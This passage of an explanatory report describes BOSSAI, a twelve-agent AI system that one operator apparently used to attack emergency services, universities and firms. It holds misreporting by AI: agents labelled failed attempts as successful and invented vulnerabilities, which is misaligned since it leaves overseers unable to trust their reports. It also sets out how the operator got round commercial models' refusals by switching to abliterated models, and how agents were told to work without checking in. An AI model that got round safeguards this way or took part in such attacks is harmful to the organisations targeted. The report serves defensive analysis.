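# How the twelve AI agents of the BOSSAI system divided the attack work

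## What BOSSAI was and how it came to light

BOSSAI is a system of twelve AI agents. According to the security company Acronis, one person in Taiwan built it and aimed it at hundreds of organisations in at least eleven countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. Acronis described the system in a long post, *BOSSAI*, on 4 November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the agents collected data or got into systems at about ten of the organisations, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. Acronis presents AI-assisted attacks as already common but regarded the division of work as new. Each agent had its own job, with some overlap, and the jobs ranged from maintaining servers to scanning and attacking.

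Criminal groups divide work among people for much the same reasons that companies do. If one person can get a similar division of labour from software, the size of the group is no longer the main limit on how many targets it can attack, so it matters how well the arrangement worked in BOSSAI. Acronis researchers, quoted in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026), said that AI "can give a single individual significantly greater reach and operational capacity" without necessarily making the attacker more sophisticated.

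### The terms

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that has a goal and some tools and carries out several steps by itself. The Thai news outlet SpringNews (2026) gives nearly the same definition in a report on BOSSAI and the Thai universities. If asked for the cheapest train to a meeting, a chatbot will write advice, whereas an agent can open the timetable, compare fares, fill in the booking form and check that the ticket has arrived. moda's *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (March 2026)* (2026), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, explains that agents can also connect to outside services and operate a computer's operating system. These abilities are also useful to attackers.

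The model opens the timetable through a surrounding program, the harness, which receives the model's request for a tool, runs the tool, returns the result, keeps notes, and repeats the loop until the task is finished. Tests by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines show how much this software matters. Earlier Claude models needed a custom toolkit, which turned their broad intentions into specific commands, to complete an attack on any of these networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, completed attacks on a minority of the networks with standard tools alone.

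An MCP server is usually a small program that connects a model to one outside tool or service through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Any agent that follows the standard can use a calendar connector, for example, to read and add appointments, without anyone writing new code for each model. BOSSAI's connectors gave its agents access to security tools, which Lagonsin says included network scanners, password-guessing software and browser automation.

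Much of that software has a legitimate use. In a penetration test, the owner of a system orders an attack on it to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. A penetration testing platform bundles the tools for the job, and in newer "agentic" platforms a language model chooses which test to try next. The software works the same way whether or not the owner has given permission, but without permission the test is a crime. BOSSAI's operator (the person who, in Acronis's account, built and ran the system) used open-source platforms of this type without the targets' permission.

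A commercial model is one that a company offers with its safety training in place, and it will normally decline if a user asks it to break into a stranger's web shop. An abliterated model is a downloadable model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses such requests. It can run on the user's own hardware, where no company can monitor it. The alteration does not make the model more skilled. Acronis found that the abliterated models in BOSSAI were less effective than the commercial ones and were also short of computing power.

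The operator carried results between the twelve agents by hand, and the agents did not exchange messages. Acronis nevertheless calls them a "mesh," which suggests that they did, and writes of them as working together.

### The stages of an intrusion

The operator's campaign against Thai universities illustrates the usual course of a break-in, which helps explain the agents' jobs. The operator began by looking for targets with search tools that index internet-connected machines, and ended up with 489 potential targets across 45 institutions. The next step was to look for weaknesses, starting with the systems that seemed most likely to have them. Automated scanning at this stage produces a list of suspected vulnerabilities, which a person or a program has to check because some are false positives.

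The third step is breaking in. At the Thai universities this meant SQL injection, an old class of attack in which a website's database treats a visitor's input as a command. Acronis confirmed that five universities were vulnerable to it. The final step is taking data, which the researchers confirmed at three of the five.

The list therefore shrank from 45 institutions to three. Most candidates drop out during the searching and checking. This work is repetitive, so software that can repeat a check hundreds of times probably saves a lone attacker the most effort there. The sequence can vary. For example, a Taipei fire department platform displayed patient records from 2018 to anyone who found it, without a login, so there was nothing to break into. All four stages also depend on other work, such as setting up servers and writing code, and some of BOSSAI's agents did only that.

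"Scope" is another term from authorised testing that recurs in the case. It normally means the set of systems that a tester's contract allows them to attack. BOSSAI had no contract, so here it means the set of targets that an agent took its task to cover.

### The server

Acronis examined the attacker's own server, whereas researchers studying an intrusion usually have to infer what the attacker did from logs and files left on the victim's systems. According to The Hacker News, the server was the operational platform for the attacks and held more than 90,000 files, though it at first looked like a misconfigured development system. The files included the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools, credentials and data belonging to victims.

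Attackers' carelessness with their own machines exposed other AI-agent operations in 2026. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes an operation against an estimated 62 organisations by ransomware affiliates, criminals who carry out extortion attacks with software that others supply. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* draws on directories that were open on a server in Hong Kong for three days in July. Acronis nevertheless considers its own find unusually detailed, because the parts of the system were together in a single working environment.

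Acronis dates its investigation only to the "recent weeks" before the post. Reyes (2026) writes in *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records* that the researchers "watched the operation for 12 days", and Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) also gives 12 days. Neither outlet did its own research on the server, so the two figures most likely come from the same source.

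Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, part of the Ministry of Justice, dates the start of the attacks on fire services to April 2026, about seven months before Acronis published, according to 張 (2026), in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體*. The researchers' own observations cover only twelve days. Saved conversations and old commands can show earlier activity, but some findings hold only for the period they examined. For example, nine of the twelve agents were in use during that period and three were idle, but an agent that was idle in the autumn may have been busy in June, or may never have worked at all.

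### What the files can establish

The files are strongest as evidence of what the operator did. The server's setup shows how the operator arranged the agents and what tools they had. The command history records what the operator typed, and the conversations record how the models responded, including when they refused. Victims' data on an attacker's disk is also good evidence that somebody took it.

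An agent's report of its own success is much weaker evidence. In one case a scanning tool reported a critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre, but the flaw did not exist. A log entry reporting a vulnerability proves only that the software produced the entry, and the target must be checked to establish whether the vulnerability is real. This is why Acronis's word "confirmed" is so important in this case, and why a count of targets is a poor guide to harm. According to Reyes, in at least eight of the countries the agents had only scanned or queued targets when the researchers looked.

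The operation also used a fleet of rented virtual servers, the operator's own graphics processors and further rented computing power. Work on those machines would appear among the 90,000 files only where it left a copy or a record on the main server. The files also cannot establish who was operating the system. Acronis is highly confident that the attacker is a single person in Hualien City, on Taiwan's east coast, but the Investigation Bureau has since named three suspects.

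The post is inconsistent about motive. Its summary identifies no clear affiliation or aim beyond compromising as many organisations as possible, "presumably to monetize the activity", but its introduction refers to "persistent espionage campaigns". Spying and theft for profit can leave very similar files behind because both involve collecting other people's data. They differ in what happens to the data afterwards. The Investigation Bureau says that the hackers sold part of the Taiwanese data, information on emergency calls, to funeral businesses. 詹 (2026) reported for Taiwan's public broadcaster, in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, that this case surfaced through a clash between an undertaker and a family in September.

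### One company's account

Nearly everything the public knows about BOSSAI's design comes from Acronis, which sells security products and so benefits from a frightening account of AI-driven attacks on Taiwanese emergency services. 中央社's *Acronis推動AI原生策略 邁向MSP自主IT新時代* (2026), a promotional notice published five weeks before the BOSSAI post, advertises the company's anti-malware, intrusion detection, vulnerability assessment and backup, as well as protection for customers whose systems run on AI. It also describes financial and government bodies in Taiwan as clients who trust the company.

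This is a reason to read the post's forecasts with care, such as its remark that the case shows the shape of things to come. It is a weaker reason to doubt the details, because Acronis had little to gain by making up many of them. It reports that agents invented findings, models refused to attack, and the operator had more output than one person could read, all of which make the system look less effective.

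The post is also inconsistent about whether data was stolen. Its summary says that breaches at emergency services and universities led to the confirmed theft of medical and personal data. But as The Hacker News noticed, its detailed account of the Taipei patient platform says only that the records were exposed. The detailed account is safer to rely on because it concerns a particular system. The post also does not say whether Acronis told the affected organisations or Taiwan's authorities, or whether the exposed data is still accessible.

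Press coverage does little to settle such questions because most of it restates the post, sometimes by way of another article. Articles that agree may therefore all rest on one source. Reyes worked from the article in The Hacker News and rates confidence in the resulting analysis as moderate for that reason. SpringNews credits Thailand's national cybersecurity agency, but the findings it reports are from Acronis.

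Some details also changed as the story was retold. The Hacker News reports that the operator selected potential targets at 45 Thai institutions. SpringNews reports that the attacker scanned all 45 and that AI made the search both fast and accurate, which is hard to reconcile with Acronis's complaints about invented findings. 商傳媒's *AI代理人資安威脅加劇 台灣緊急應變系統曾遭攻擊網鎖定* (2026) describes an attempt to paralyse critical operations in Taiwan's emergency response system. The Hacker News's target-by-target account of the emergency services includes scans, login attempts and data collection, but no attempt to shut anything down. Where the accounts differ, the one closest to Acronis's detailed findings deserves the most trust.

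The only significant source besides Acronis is the Investigation Bureau, which also uses the name BOSSAI and describes an automated attack system with several AI agents, run through virtual servers abroad. The Bureau made its case public on 16 November, twelve days after Acronis published its post, so its investigators could have taken the name and part of the description from there. The Bureau's account, as 張 reports it, does not give the number of agents, list their jobs or name any models, so Acronis is the only source for those details.

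## The twelve agents and the jobs they were given

In the caption to its diagram of the mesh, Acronis divides the twelve agents into those that built and maintained infrastructure and those that scanned for vulnerabilities and attacked.

Press accounts of the post divide the work more finely. Lagonsin lists infrastructure management, scanning, report generation and exploitation (using a vulnerability to get into a system). Radar Digital leaves out report generation and adds tool development. SpringNews describes duties ranging from surveying systems for weaknesses to supporting attacks and extracting data. Combined, these lists give five jobs if extracting data counts as part of the attack. In an intrusion, each job normally has the following inputs and results.

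| Job | What it takes in | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Building and maintaining infrastructure | The operator's requirements and the current state of the machines | Working servers, connections and software |
| Developing tools | A description of a task that the available software does not do | A program that does it |
| Scanning for vulnerabilities | A list of organisations or internet addresses | A list of suspected weaknesses |
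| Carrying out attacks | A target and a suspected weakness | Access, data or a record of failure |
| Writing reports | Raw output from scans and attacks | A summary for the operator or another agent |

Neither Lagonsin nor Radar Digital gives the number of agents assigned to each job. With nine active agents and five jobs, at least one job must have had more than one agent, unless some jobs are missing from the lists.

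An agent's instructions, tools and starting records determine its job. Twelve agents need not mean twelve different models, because the same model can manage servers in one session and write code in another. Splitting the work helps because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that deals only with servers does not have to carry thousands of lines of scan results. Separate agents also let the operator choose a different model for each job, which mattered in BOSSAI because the commercial models would build but mostly would not attack.

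### Preparing the attacks

An operation with many rented servers involves a lot of routine work. Somebody has to install software on each server, keep it connected, watch for full disks and repair whatever breaks. A system administrator does the same work for a small company, and most of it requires no mention of a victim. It still matters to the attack, because if a server fails during an overnight scan, the scanning agent has nothing to pass on the next day.

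According to 張's account of the Taiwanese investigation, the operator also used the servers as a springboard to reach the targets. An organisation that checks its logs after such an attack will usually find the address of a rented machine, which is little help in working out where the attacker lives. Hosting companies sometimes close these machines after complaints, and an agent that can build a replacement on request saves a lone attacker a tedious job.

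Tool development is close to infrastructure work, and the same agents may have done both. Only Radar Digital names tool development as a separate function, but Lagonsin reports that commercial models did coding as well as infrastructure work, which is consistent with this. Attackers need their own programs mainly for tasks too specific for general-purpose software, such as converting one tool's output into a form another can read.

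The operation in Mexico probably needed programs like this. Reyes reports that the operator assembled about 206,800 home phone records, with names and addresses, from government statistics, postal code lists and telecommunications authority data. Lagonsin adds that a separate effort copied roughly 124,000 more records from a directory website. Neither attributes the work to a particular agent or describes a break-in there. But people typically write short programs to combine sources in different formats or copy a website page by page, and language models are good at writing such programs.

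### Finding weaknesses and using them

Booz Allen, an American consultancy that works on cyber defence, divides an attack into seven stages in its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The attacker gathers information about the target, gets in, secures a stable presence, obtains passwords or other credentials, gains greater privileges, moves on to other machines and finally achieves the objective, which is typically control of the whole network. BOSSAI's scanning agents worked on the first stage, and its attacking agents were responsible for the rest.

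Scans vary in depth. According to The Hacker News, the agents only identified the software running on the fire-department systems of five Taiwanese cities. An attacker who knows a product and its version can look up its published flaws. A deeper scan tests for the flaws themselves. This happened at the national disaster-response centre, where a tool reported a flaw that did not exist. The operator then has to rank the suspected weaknesses, as at the Thai universities, because nobody has time to follow up all of them.

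The attacking agents started from such leads, and the methods that The Hacker News describes were simple. The agents used default credentials to log into a database administration panel at a company that supplies fire-dispatch technology, which gave them access to at least 18 tables. They tried to guess passwords at the national fire agency's login portal, without confirmed success. They took the Taipei dispatch records through the dispatch system's API, an interface that lets programs request data from each other. They also used SQL injection against a Taiwanese lending firm, and Lagonsin reports 16 confirmed points on the firm's systems where it worked.

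"Carrying out attacks" was a narrower job in practice than the name suggests, because most of these results skip the middle of Booz Allen's sequence. The agents took data directly from an internet-facing system, so they didn't need to settle in or move through the victim's network. At the dispatch supplier, they did try to settle in by installing a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder return to a server and control it, but they failed. None of the successes that Reyes lists involves moving from one machine to another inside a network, although a skilled human team often spends most of its effort on that stage.

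SpringNews treats data extraction as its own duty. It can be separate work, because an attacker who gets into a database still has to work out which tables are worth copying. At two of the five vulnerable Thai universities, for example, the researchers confirmed no theft.

### Reports as the link between jobs

In an authorised penetration test, the client pays for a report that lists the weaknesses, ranks them by severity and explains how to fix them. BOSSAI had no client, but reports were still important because the operator often pasted one agent's report into another agent to continue an attack.

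A summary is much easier to pass on than a scanner's raw output, which can run to thousands of lines, but it leaves out details and may present a doubtful result as certain. Suppose a scan gets an odd response from a server and the report lists this as a vulnerability. The attacking agent that reads the report can't see the response itself, so it may spend hours on the supposed vulnerability. According to Radar Digital, some of BOSSAI's agents did classify failed attempts as successful attacks and produce incorrect reports. When one agent works from another's report, such a mistake can spoil its work too.

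### Overlapping roles

Acronis describes the roles as "separate, though at times overlapping". Some overlap is hard to avoid, since the best way to check a suspected weakness is often to try exploiting it, which turns a scan into an attack. Similarly, an attacking agent that finds a second database on a server has to do a little scanning before going further. Any agent may also write up its own results instead of leaving this to a report writer.

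Overlap has some advantages. If one agent stops working or refuses a task, another can take over, and two agents that examine the same system may notice different things. A second look could also expose false positives, which BOSSAI produced in large numbers. But a second look only helps if it is independent. Two agents that read the same scanner output will probably make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the finding look more reliable than it is.

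Duplicated work was probably a bigger problem in BOSSAI than it would be in a team of people. Two colleagues working on the same server will usually talk and divide the work. In BOSSAI, one agent could learn that another had already scanned a university only if the operator told it. Otherwise it might repeat the scan, which would use computing time, give the target another chance to notice, and add another report to a pile that was already too big for one person.

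The operator also coordinated the agents. None of the press accounts mentions an agent that did this, and SpringNews says that a single person assigned the work.

### The idle agents

Several ordinary reasons could explain why three agents were idle. An agent that builds servers has little to do once the servers are running. Others may have been spares, failed experiments or replacements for agents that the operator had stopped using.

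Unlike an idle employee, an idle agent costs almost nothing to keep, because it consists largely of saved instructions and settings and uses computing power only when it runs. An operator therefore has no strong reason to delete agents that are no longer useful, so the number of agents in a system tends to overstate what it can do. Nine is a better measure of BOSSAI's size than twelve. Even nine may be too high, because adding an agent to a graphics processor that is already busy mostly slows the other agents using it.

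### The shared equipment

Lagonsin names the security tools behind BOSSAI's MCP servers, all of them well known in the trade. By function, they fall into six types.

| Tool | What it does without a language model | What remains for a person or an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Network scanner | Finds which machines respond and what services they run | Choosing the addresses and deciding which results matter |
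| Database-attack tool | Tests websites for SQL injection and can extract data | Finding likely websites and judging what the data is worth |
| Library of known attacks | Supplies ready-made attacks on published flaws | Matching an attack to a system and understanding why it failed |
| Password guesser | Tries many logins in succession | Choosing the account and the likely passwords |
| Code analyser | Turns a finished program back into something a specialist can read | Working out what the program does and where it is weak |
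| Browser automation | Opens web pages, follows links and fills in forms | Deciding where to go and what to enter |

The operator's open-source penetration testing platforms already combine many such functions. If a platform comes with its own agents for scanning and attacking, whoever downloads it gets part of a division of labour ready-made. The results still need checking. Lagonsin reports that with one penetration testing tool in BOSSAI, more than half of the findings rated high or critical were false positives. An attacker would follow up findings with those ratings first.

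Such platforms are difficult to withdraw once they are public. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the security company ThreatBook discontinued its AI penetration testing tool CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it. Independent copies remain accessible, and other developers can maintain them. Acronis says its own investigation raises questions about the future use of open-source platforms. There seems to be no simple answer, because defenders with small budgets use the same free software to test their own systems.

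The rest of the equipment was computing power, some rented and some owned by the operator. Virtual servers are cheap and suit work such as scanning, which needs a network connection but can run slowly. Language models need much more computing power. A commercial model runs in its developer's data centre, so the user needs only an account, but anyone who runs a downloaded model has to provide the processors. The attacking agents relied almost entirely on downloaded models run locally, so the most sensitive part of the operation also demanded the most from the operator's hardware.

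Limited hardware can restrict the size of the model and the number of agents that run at once. Renting more processors relieves the shortage, but it costs money and puts part of the work on someone else's machine.

### What the agents added to the tools

Every security tool that Lagonsin names was available before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Scanners could already check thousands of addresses overnight without a language model, and database-attack tools could find and exploit SQL injection vulnerabilities with little human help. One person with ordinary scripts could have done much of BOSSAI's scanning, so its scans of systems in many countries are weak evidence for the value of its agents.

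The agents mainly did the work that the tools leave undone. A conventional script usually stops or continues with bad data when it hits an unexpected error, whereas an agent can read the error message and try something else. An agent can also compare the results of two tools or work through a page of documentation, tasks that a person previously had to do for each target.

American officials describe agentic attack software in similar terms. The cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance on it on 30 November 2026. According to 商傳媒's *AI自主攻擊入侵美聯邦機構 CISA發布指引急防「機器速度」威脅* (2026), CISA considers that these tools leave attackers' tactics unchanged but greatly increase the scale and speed of attacks. The FBI regards the shorter gaps between attack steps as the main danger of ARTEX, one of these frameworks. BOSSAI could shorten these gaps only in part. A single agent could move quickly from one tool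 to another, but the work waited for the operator whenever it had to pass to a different agent.

Agents might also find weaknesses that conventional scanners tend to miss. Lagonsin reports that a mobile payment service accepted cards even when the user entered the wrong security code. A scanner may well overlook this fault because nothing crashes and the page works as its programmers wrote it. Recognising it requires knowing what a security code is for. The Hacker News reports that the agents found an encryption key in the public code of an emergency management website, which exposed an administrator's identity. Simple software can search code for keys, but working out what a particular key unlocks takes more understanding. The researchers confirmed no break-in at that site, so the discovery may have been of little use to the operator.

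How much an agent can contribute also depends on its model. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stole all the personal data in a simulation of the Equifax breach, a very costly theft from an American credit bureau. It recognised a published flaw and wrote the code to exploit it without looking anything up. A weaker model might need a ready-made attack from a library to do the same.

Better surrounding software can compensate for a weaker model, however. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one of the 18 models, Claude Mythos, completed a break-in on a live network when Booz Allen first tested them, but that a cheap harness then let the others catch up. Booz Allen concludes that the risk comes from the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy, and that testing models alone understates it. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the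 subject, but its conclusion is relevant to BOSSAI. The attacking agents in BOSSAI ran on the less effective models, so they probably owed much of what they achieved to their harnesses and tools.

The confirmed break-ins do not show how much the agents added. Reyes attributes the successes to default credentials, exposed interfaces and SQL injection, and observes that none needed a new technique. Older software can find all three weaknesses. A fair test would give one person the same tools for the same few months, first with the agents and then without them, and count the organisations broken into each time. Without such a comparison, it is reasonable to credit the agents with saving the operator a great deal of routine work, but not with enabling break-ins that the tools alone could not have achieved.

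## Which AI models did the building and which did the attacking

The agents' conversations show that the operator used different kinds of language models for building and attacking. Lagonsin reports that the operator used commercial models more often for infrastructure and coding. According to The Hacker News, the attacking agents ran "almost entirely" on abliterated models, on processors the operator owned or rented.

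Acronis says this split arose because the commercial models refused to attack, which forced the operator to use abliterated models that were worse at the job.

Neither Acronis's summary nor Lagonsin and Reyes name the models or count the refusals. A count would be useful, because three refusals out of three requests are much weaker evidence than three hundred out of three hundred.

### What the commercial models would do

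Acronis writes that the commercial models would "aid and abet" the operator in various ways but resisted every prompt aimed at finding or exploiting a vulnerability. The operator therefore probably needed abliterated models for much of the scanning as well as for the break-ins. It is less clear which kind of model wrote the reports. A commercial model might have summarised a scanner's output as routine office work, or resisted because the output lists ways into somebody else's system.

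The models helped with the building because a request to set up a server or repair a program looks much the same whether it comes from a student, a shop or a criminal. A company could train its model to refuse all such requests, but it would lose most of its programming customers. A public radio report from WYSU (2026) describes how large AI companies employ many workers to teach models when and how to refuse. Even with narrower rules, some harmful requests still get through, and users complain that the models refuse harmless ones.

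Coding is harder to classify than server maintenance. A program that copies a website page by page could be used by a price comparison service or by someone collecting strangers' phone numbers, as the operator did in Mexico. A commercial model could have written the operator's code for this without being asked about a vulnerability. No source documents that one did, but the example shows that refusing hacking requests would not prevent all the harm in this case.

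### How the models refused

The accounts differ on how consistent the refusals were. According to Acronis's summary, every prompt of the relevant type met with resistance. The Hacker News says that commercial models "mostly refused" to help with attacks, and Lagonsin says that they refused in several cases. These statements are compatible if "resistance" includes responses short of a refusal, such as a warning or a question. But "mostly" suggests that some requests may have succeeded, so commercial models may have done some of the attack work.

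Several models repeatedly asked the operator to prove that the requested action was legal, and refused when no proof came. A professional penetration tester would have an engagement letter signed by the client, so by asking for it, a model can help professionals without helping everyone who claims to be one. However, a model usually cannot check the letter with the client. Acronis does not know how the models would have responded to a forged letter, which would have been a harder test than providing no proof.

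The operator also tried Chinese "commercial open-source" models, but Acronis reports that these too refused hacking instructions and lectured the operator on cyber laws. The best-known chatbots use closed models, which CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counter-terrorism centre at the American military academy West Point, defines as models that people can reach only through the developer's interface. Open-weight models, like the Chinese ones, are files that anyone can download. Their safety training comes with the file, so a downloaded model can still refuse instructions, but anyone who has the file can alter the model.

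The Chinese models' refusals suggest that a model's willingness to attack in BOSSAI depended on whether its safety training was intact. Being downloadable did not by itself make a model willing. Once someone removes the safety training, few guardrails seem to remain. CTC Sentinel describes a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism that compared how willing the major closed and open-weight models were to help and how much practical help they gave. The pilot found almost no guardrails on the abliterated models. It tested help with terrorism, so it is only indirect evidence about hacking, but the operator's experience supports the same conclusion.

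### Whether the refusals caused the switch

Acronis's statement that the models refused is among the more reliable findings in the case, because a refusal happens entirely within the conversation, while an agent's report of a successful attack can only be confirmed with evidence from outside it.

Its claim that the refusals *forced* the operator to change models is less certain, because it is about the operator's reasons. In Lagonsin's version, the refusals made the operator rely "more heavily" on altered local models, which suggests that the operator was already using some. An attacker also has other reasons to prefer a local model. The company behind a commercial model may monitor conversations, close an account, or give its records to the police. Someone who already owns graphics processors can also run a local model without paying for each request.

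The published accounts do not show whether the operator installed the abliterated models before or after commercial models refused to attack. Acronis's explanation would be hard to doubt if the refusals came first, but if the abliterated models were there from the start, the refusals may have done little more than confirm a choice. Still, the operator evidently kept asking commercial models for help with attacks, since several of them had to ask for proof repeatedly. Someone who preferred local models for secrecy would have had little reason to do that.

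### What the switch cost the operator

Acronis calls the abliterated models less effective, but it did not compare them with the commercial ones on the same tasks under controlled conditions. Tracebit, a security company that sells decoys for detecting intruders, has run a test closer to that. Its *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* describes 82 attacks, carried out in September 2026 or earlier, on a practice network in Amazon's cloud. The attacker was either Qwen3.8-27B, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, or an abliterated version of it. The original gained administrator control in 20.5% of its runs, and the abliterated versions in 2.3%.

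The versions share the same design and size, so the gap probably comes from the alteration. The percentages are consistent with eight successes in 39 runs for the original and one in 43 for the altered versions. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but the ninefold difference is only a rough estimate because the numbers are small and the altered versions succeeded just once. Other models may also lose less when altered.

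In the test, the original Qwen model carried out the attacks in at least a fifth of its runs, even though it still had its safety training. Whether a model refuses evidently depends on the model and the circumstances, so a request that was refused in BOSSAI might succeed elsewhere.

BOSSAI's attacking models probably had a second handicap, their small size. Larger models are generally more capable, but they need more memory. Each parameter, one of the numbers that make up a model, normally takes two bytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 gigabytes. Few consumer graphics cards have more than 32 gigabytes. Users can shrink a model by storing the numbers less precisely, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. The text an agent reads also takes up memory, so a long scan result may not fit on a small machine. In its summary, Acronis describes the local models only as "resource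 constrained" and does not give their sizes, but memory is the usual constraint.

Acronis notes that lower-tier models may be prone to hallucination (stating invented things as fact), especially when they handle a lot of data. Scanning hundreds of organisations produces plenty of it. According to Lagonsin, the altered models were less dependable and sometimes reported false findings or missed targets, which made extra work. The operator had to do that work, so the switch used up the time the agents were supposed to save.

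The shortage of hardware may be easier to solve than the loss of skill. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports on a company that runs altered models, including a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, and sells access to them online. Customers of such a service don't need powerful processors, although the company could in principle see what they do with the models. The co-founder says the aim is to let defenders imitate attackers quickly. The company offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits, but critics expect people to misuse the service.

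### Did the refusals work?

The refusals arguably worked, since they moved the attacks onto weaker models. The refusals appear in the conversations, Acronis links them to the switch, and both Acronis and Lagonsin describe the replacement models as less effective or less dependable. Tracebit's test gives some independent support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stole all the data in Anthropic's Equifax simulation, which suggests how much a capable commercial model could have added if it had not refused.

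But the extra mistakes in BOSSAI cannot all be put down to the switch. Commercial models also hallucinate, and the operator's penetration testing tools might have produced some of the false positives whichever model was using them. No published account identifies an organisation that escaped because the attacking model was too weak, though the gap in capability makes it reasonable to infer that some did.

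There is also a case that the refusals failed. Commercial models helped to build the system, the attacks went ahead, and the agents obtained data or access at about ten organisations. Replacement models were also easy to find. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the model-sharing platform hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were tagged as having had their safeguards removed. The platform took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remain. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that open-weight models were becoming "almost as good as frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. His company sells protection against such attacks, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but if he is right, attackers who switch to downloaded models lose less capability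 each year.

Even models trained to refuse harmful requests do not always refuse them. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found that several criminal operations used Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent, in campaigns lasting weeks.

However, it is uncertain how much the commercial models' help mattered. Setting up servers and writing small programs are common skills, and the operator might have managed without help, only more slowly. An abliterated model could also have done some of the work. No source identifies a part of BOSSAI that would not have existed without a commercial model. Showing that the help was essential would require knowing what the operator could do alone, and a finished server is poor evidence of that.

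A company that trains its model to refuse can stop that model from taking part in an attack, but it cannot stop the user from downloading another one. The refusals in BOSSAI did fairly well at keeping the models that refused out of the attack, at least for the steps that were recognisably hacking, but they were plainly not enough to prevent harm to people.

The logs don show how much harm the refusals prevented, because they record only a campaign in which models refused. Measuring that would require repeating the campaign with commercial models that were willing to attack. Another trial, in which commercial models also refused to build anything, would show how much their help with building had contributed. Researchers could run similar trials on practice networks, as Tracebit did on a small scale, but not on real fire departments and universities.

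The refusals probably made the operation slower and less accurate without preventing it. They may have made little difference at the organisations where the agents succeeded, because a model with good tools could exploit the weaknesses there fairly easily. A stronger model would have helped the operator most against better-defended organisations, but the server's records can't show whether it would have broken into them.

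## How one person ran agents against hundreds of targets

Whichever model an agent used, the operator had to move its results. According to Radar Digital, the operator carried both instructions and results between the tools.

Pasting one agent's report into another takes seconds, but it is the smallest part of the handover. The operator first has to notice that an agent has finished, read enough of its report to judge whether anything is useful, and decide which agent should have it. The receiving agent also needs a new task. Someone has to keep track of what all the agents are doing, because the agents don't have that information about each other.

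### Nine connections instead of 36

BOSSAI's nine active agents formed a star network, in which each agent had one link, to the operator. In a full mesh, every member links directly to every other, so a network of n members has n(n − 1)/2 links. That would have been 36 links for the nine active agents, or 66 for all twelve. Some people use "mesh" more loosely for any network with several routes between its members, but BOSSAI wasn't a mesh in that sense either, because the only route from one agent to another went through the operator.

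A star is easier to build than a full mesh. A tenth agent would add only one link to a star, compared with nine to a mesh, and the operator needs no software to coordinate the agents. But everything has to pass through the operator. Each of the nine agents could have a result that any of the other eight needed, which makes 72 possible kinds of handover, and the operator had to make every one that was wanted. While the operator slept, an agent could finish its task, but no other agent could use the result until morning.

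A star also makes it awkward for agents to ask each other questions. In a real mesh, an attacking agent that doubts a reported weakness can ask the scanning agent what the server's response looked like. In BOSSAI, the operator would have had to relay both the question and the answer.

One advantage of carrying results by hand is that the operator could throw out a doubtful finding before an attacking agent spent a night on it. This only helps if the operator has time to read the findings properly. It is unclear whether the operator wanted this check or never got round to linking the agents.

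The BOSSAI agents worked together, as Acronis puts it, in the sense that their results contributed to the same attacks. They did not plan attacks among themselves, although the word "mesh", taken literally, implies that they did.

### What ran without the operator

The agents automated the work within each task. Once an agent had a list of addresses and a goal, it could run a scanner, deal with an error, go on to the next address and write up what it found, while another agent did the same with a different list. According to Lagonsin, the researchers think the important change is that one individual can investigate and attack many more targets in parallel.

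The operator still had to hand out the tasks and pass on the results. It is less clear who chose the targets. According to Lagonsin, the operator found the Thai universities and put the most likely ones first, but the wording in The Hacker News could mean that the agents selected them. Both may be true, since an agent can sort a list that a person has asked for. The operator probably chose the campaigns (Thai universities, Mexican households), and the agents made many of the smaller choices within them.

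### The instruction not to interrupt

Acronis reports that the operator gave the models "excessive autonomy" and instructed them not to bother the operator. Agents in ordinary use often stop to ask for permission or a missing detail, which is a small nuisance with one agent. If nine agents each had a question every half hour, the operator would face one roughly every three minutes, on top of the handovers. That would be an obvious reason to tell the agents to work without asking.

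The drawback is that an unsure agent has to guess, and the operator may never learn that it was unsure. Lagonsin describes an agent that was searching for targets in Mexico and came across a machine belonging to the Honduran military. The agent judged the machine to be out of scope and dropped it. Acronis counts the machine among the potentially lucrative targets that the agents passed over, and regards this as an ironic result of their autonomy.

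The agent's decision was reasonable, given that its search concerned Mexico. But the operator apparently wanted access to as many organisations as possible, and would presumably have liked to hear about Honduras. A human assistant who knew this would have mentioned it. The instruction may not be the only reason the agent didn't. An agent asks when it is unsure, and one that is confident that Honduras lies outside a Mexican search has no reason to ask. A better description of what the operator wanted might have helped more than permission to interrupt.

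Acronis warns of scope drift, in which an agent working without restriction gradually strays from its task. In an authorised penetration test, the agent could take the tester into systems that the client does not own. In an operation like BOSSAI, it could attack victims the operator never chose, and nobody would be supervising closely enough to notice.

Radar Digital points out that the system did not work entirely on its own. The agents had "excessive autonomy" only during a task, when the operator supervised them very loosely. Once the task was over, they depended on the operator completely.

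### Thailand: from 45 institutions to three

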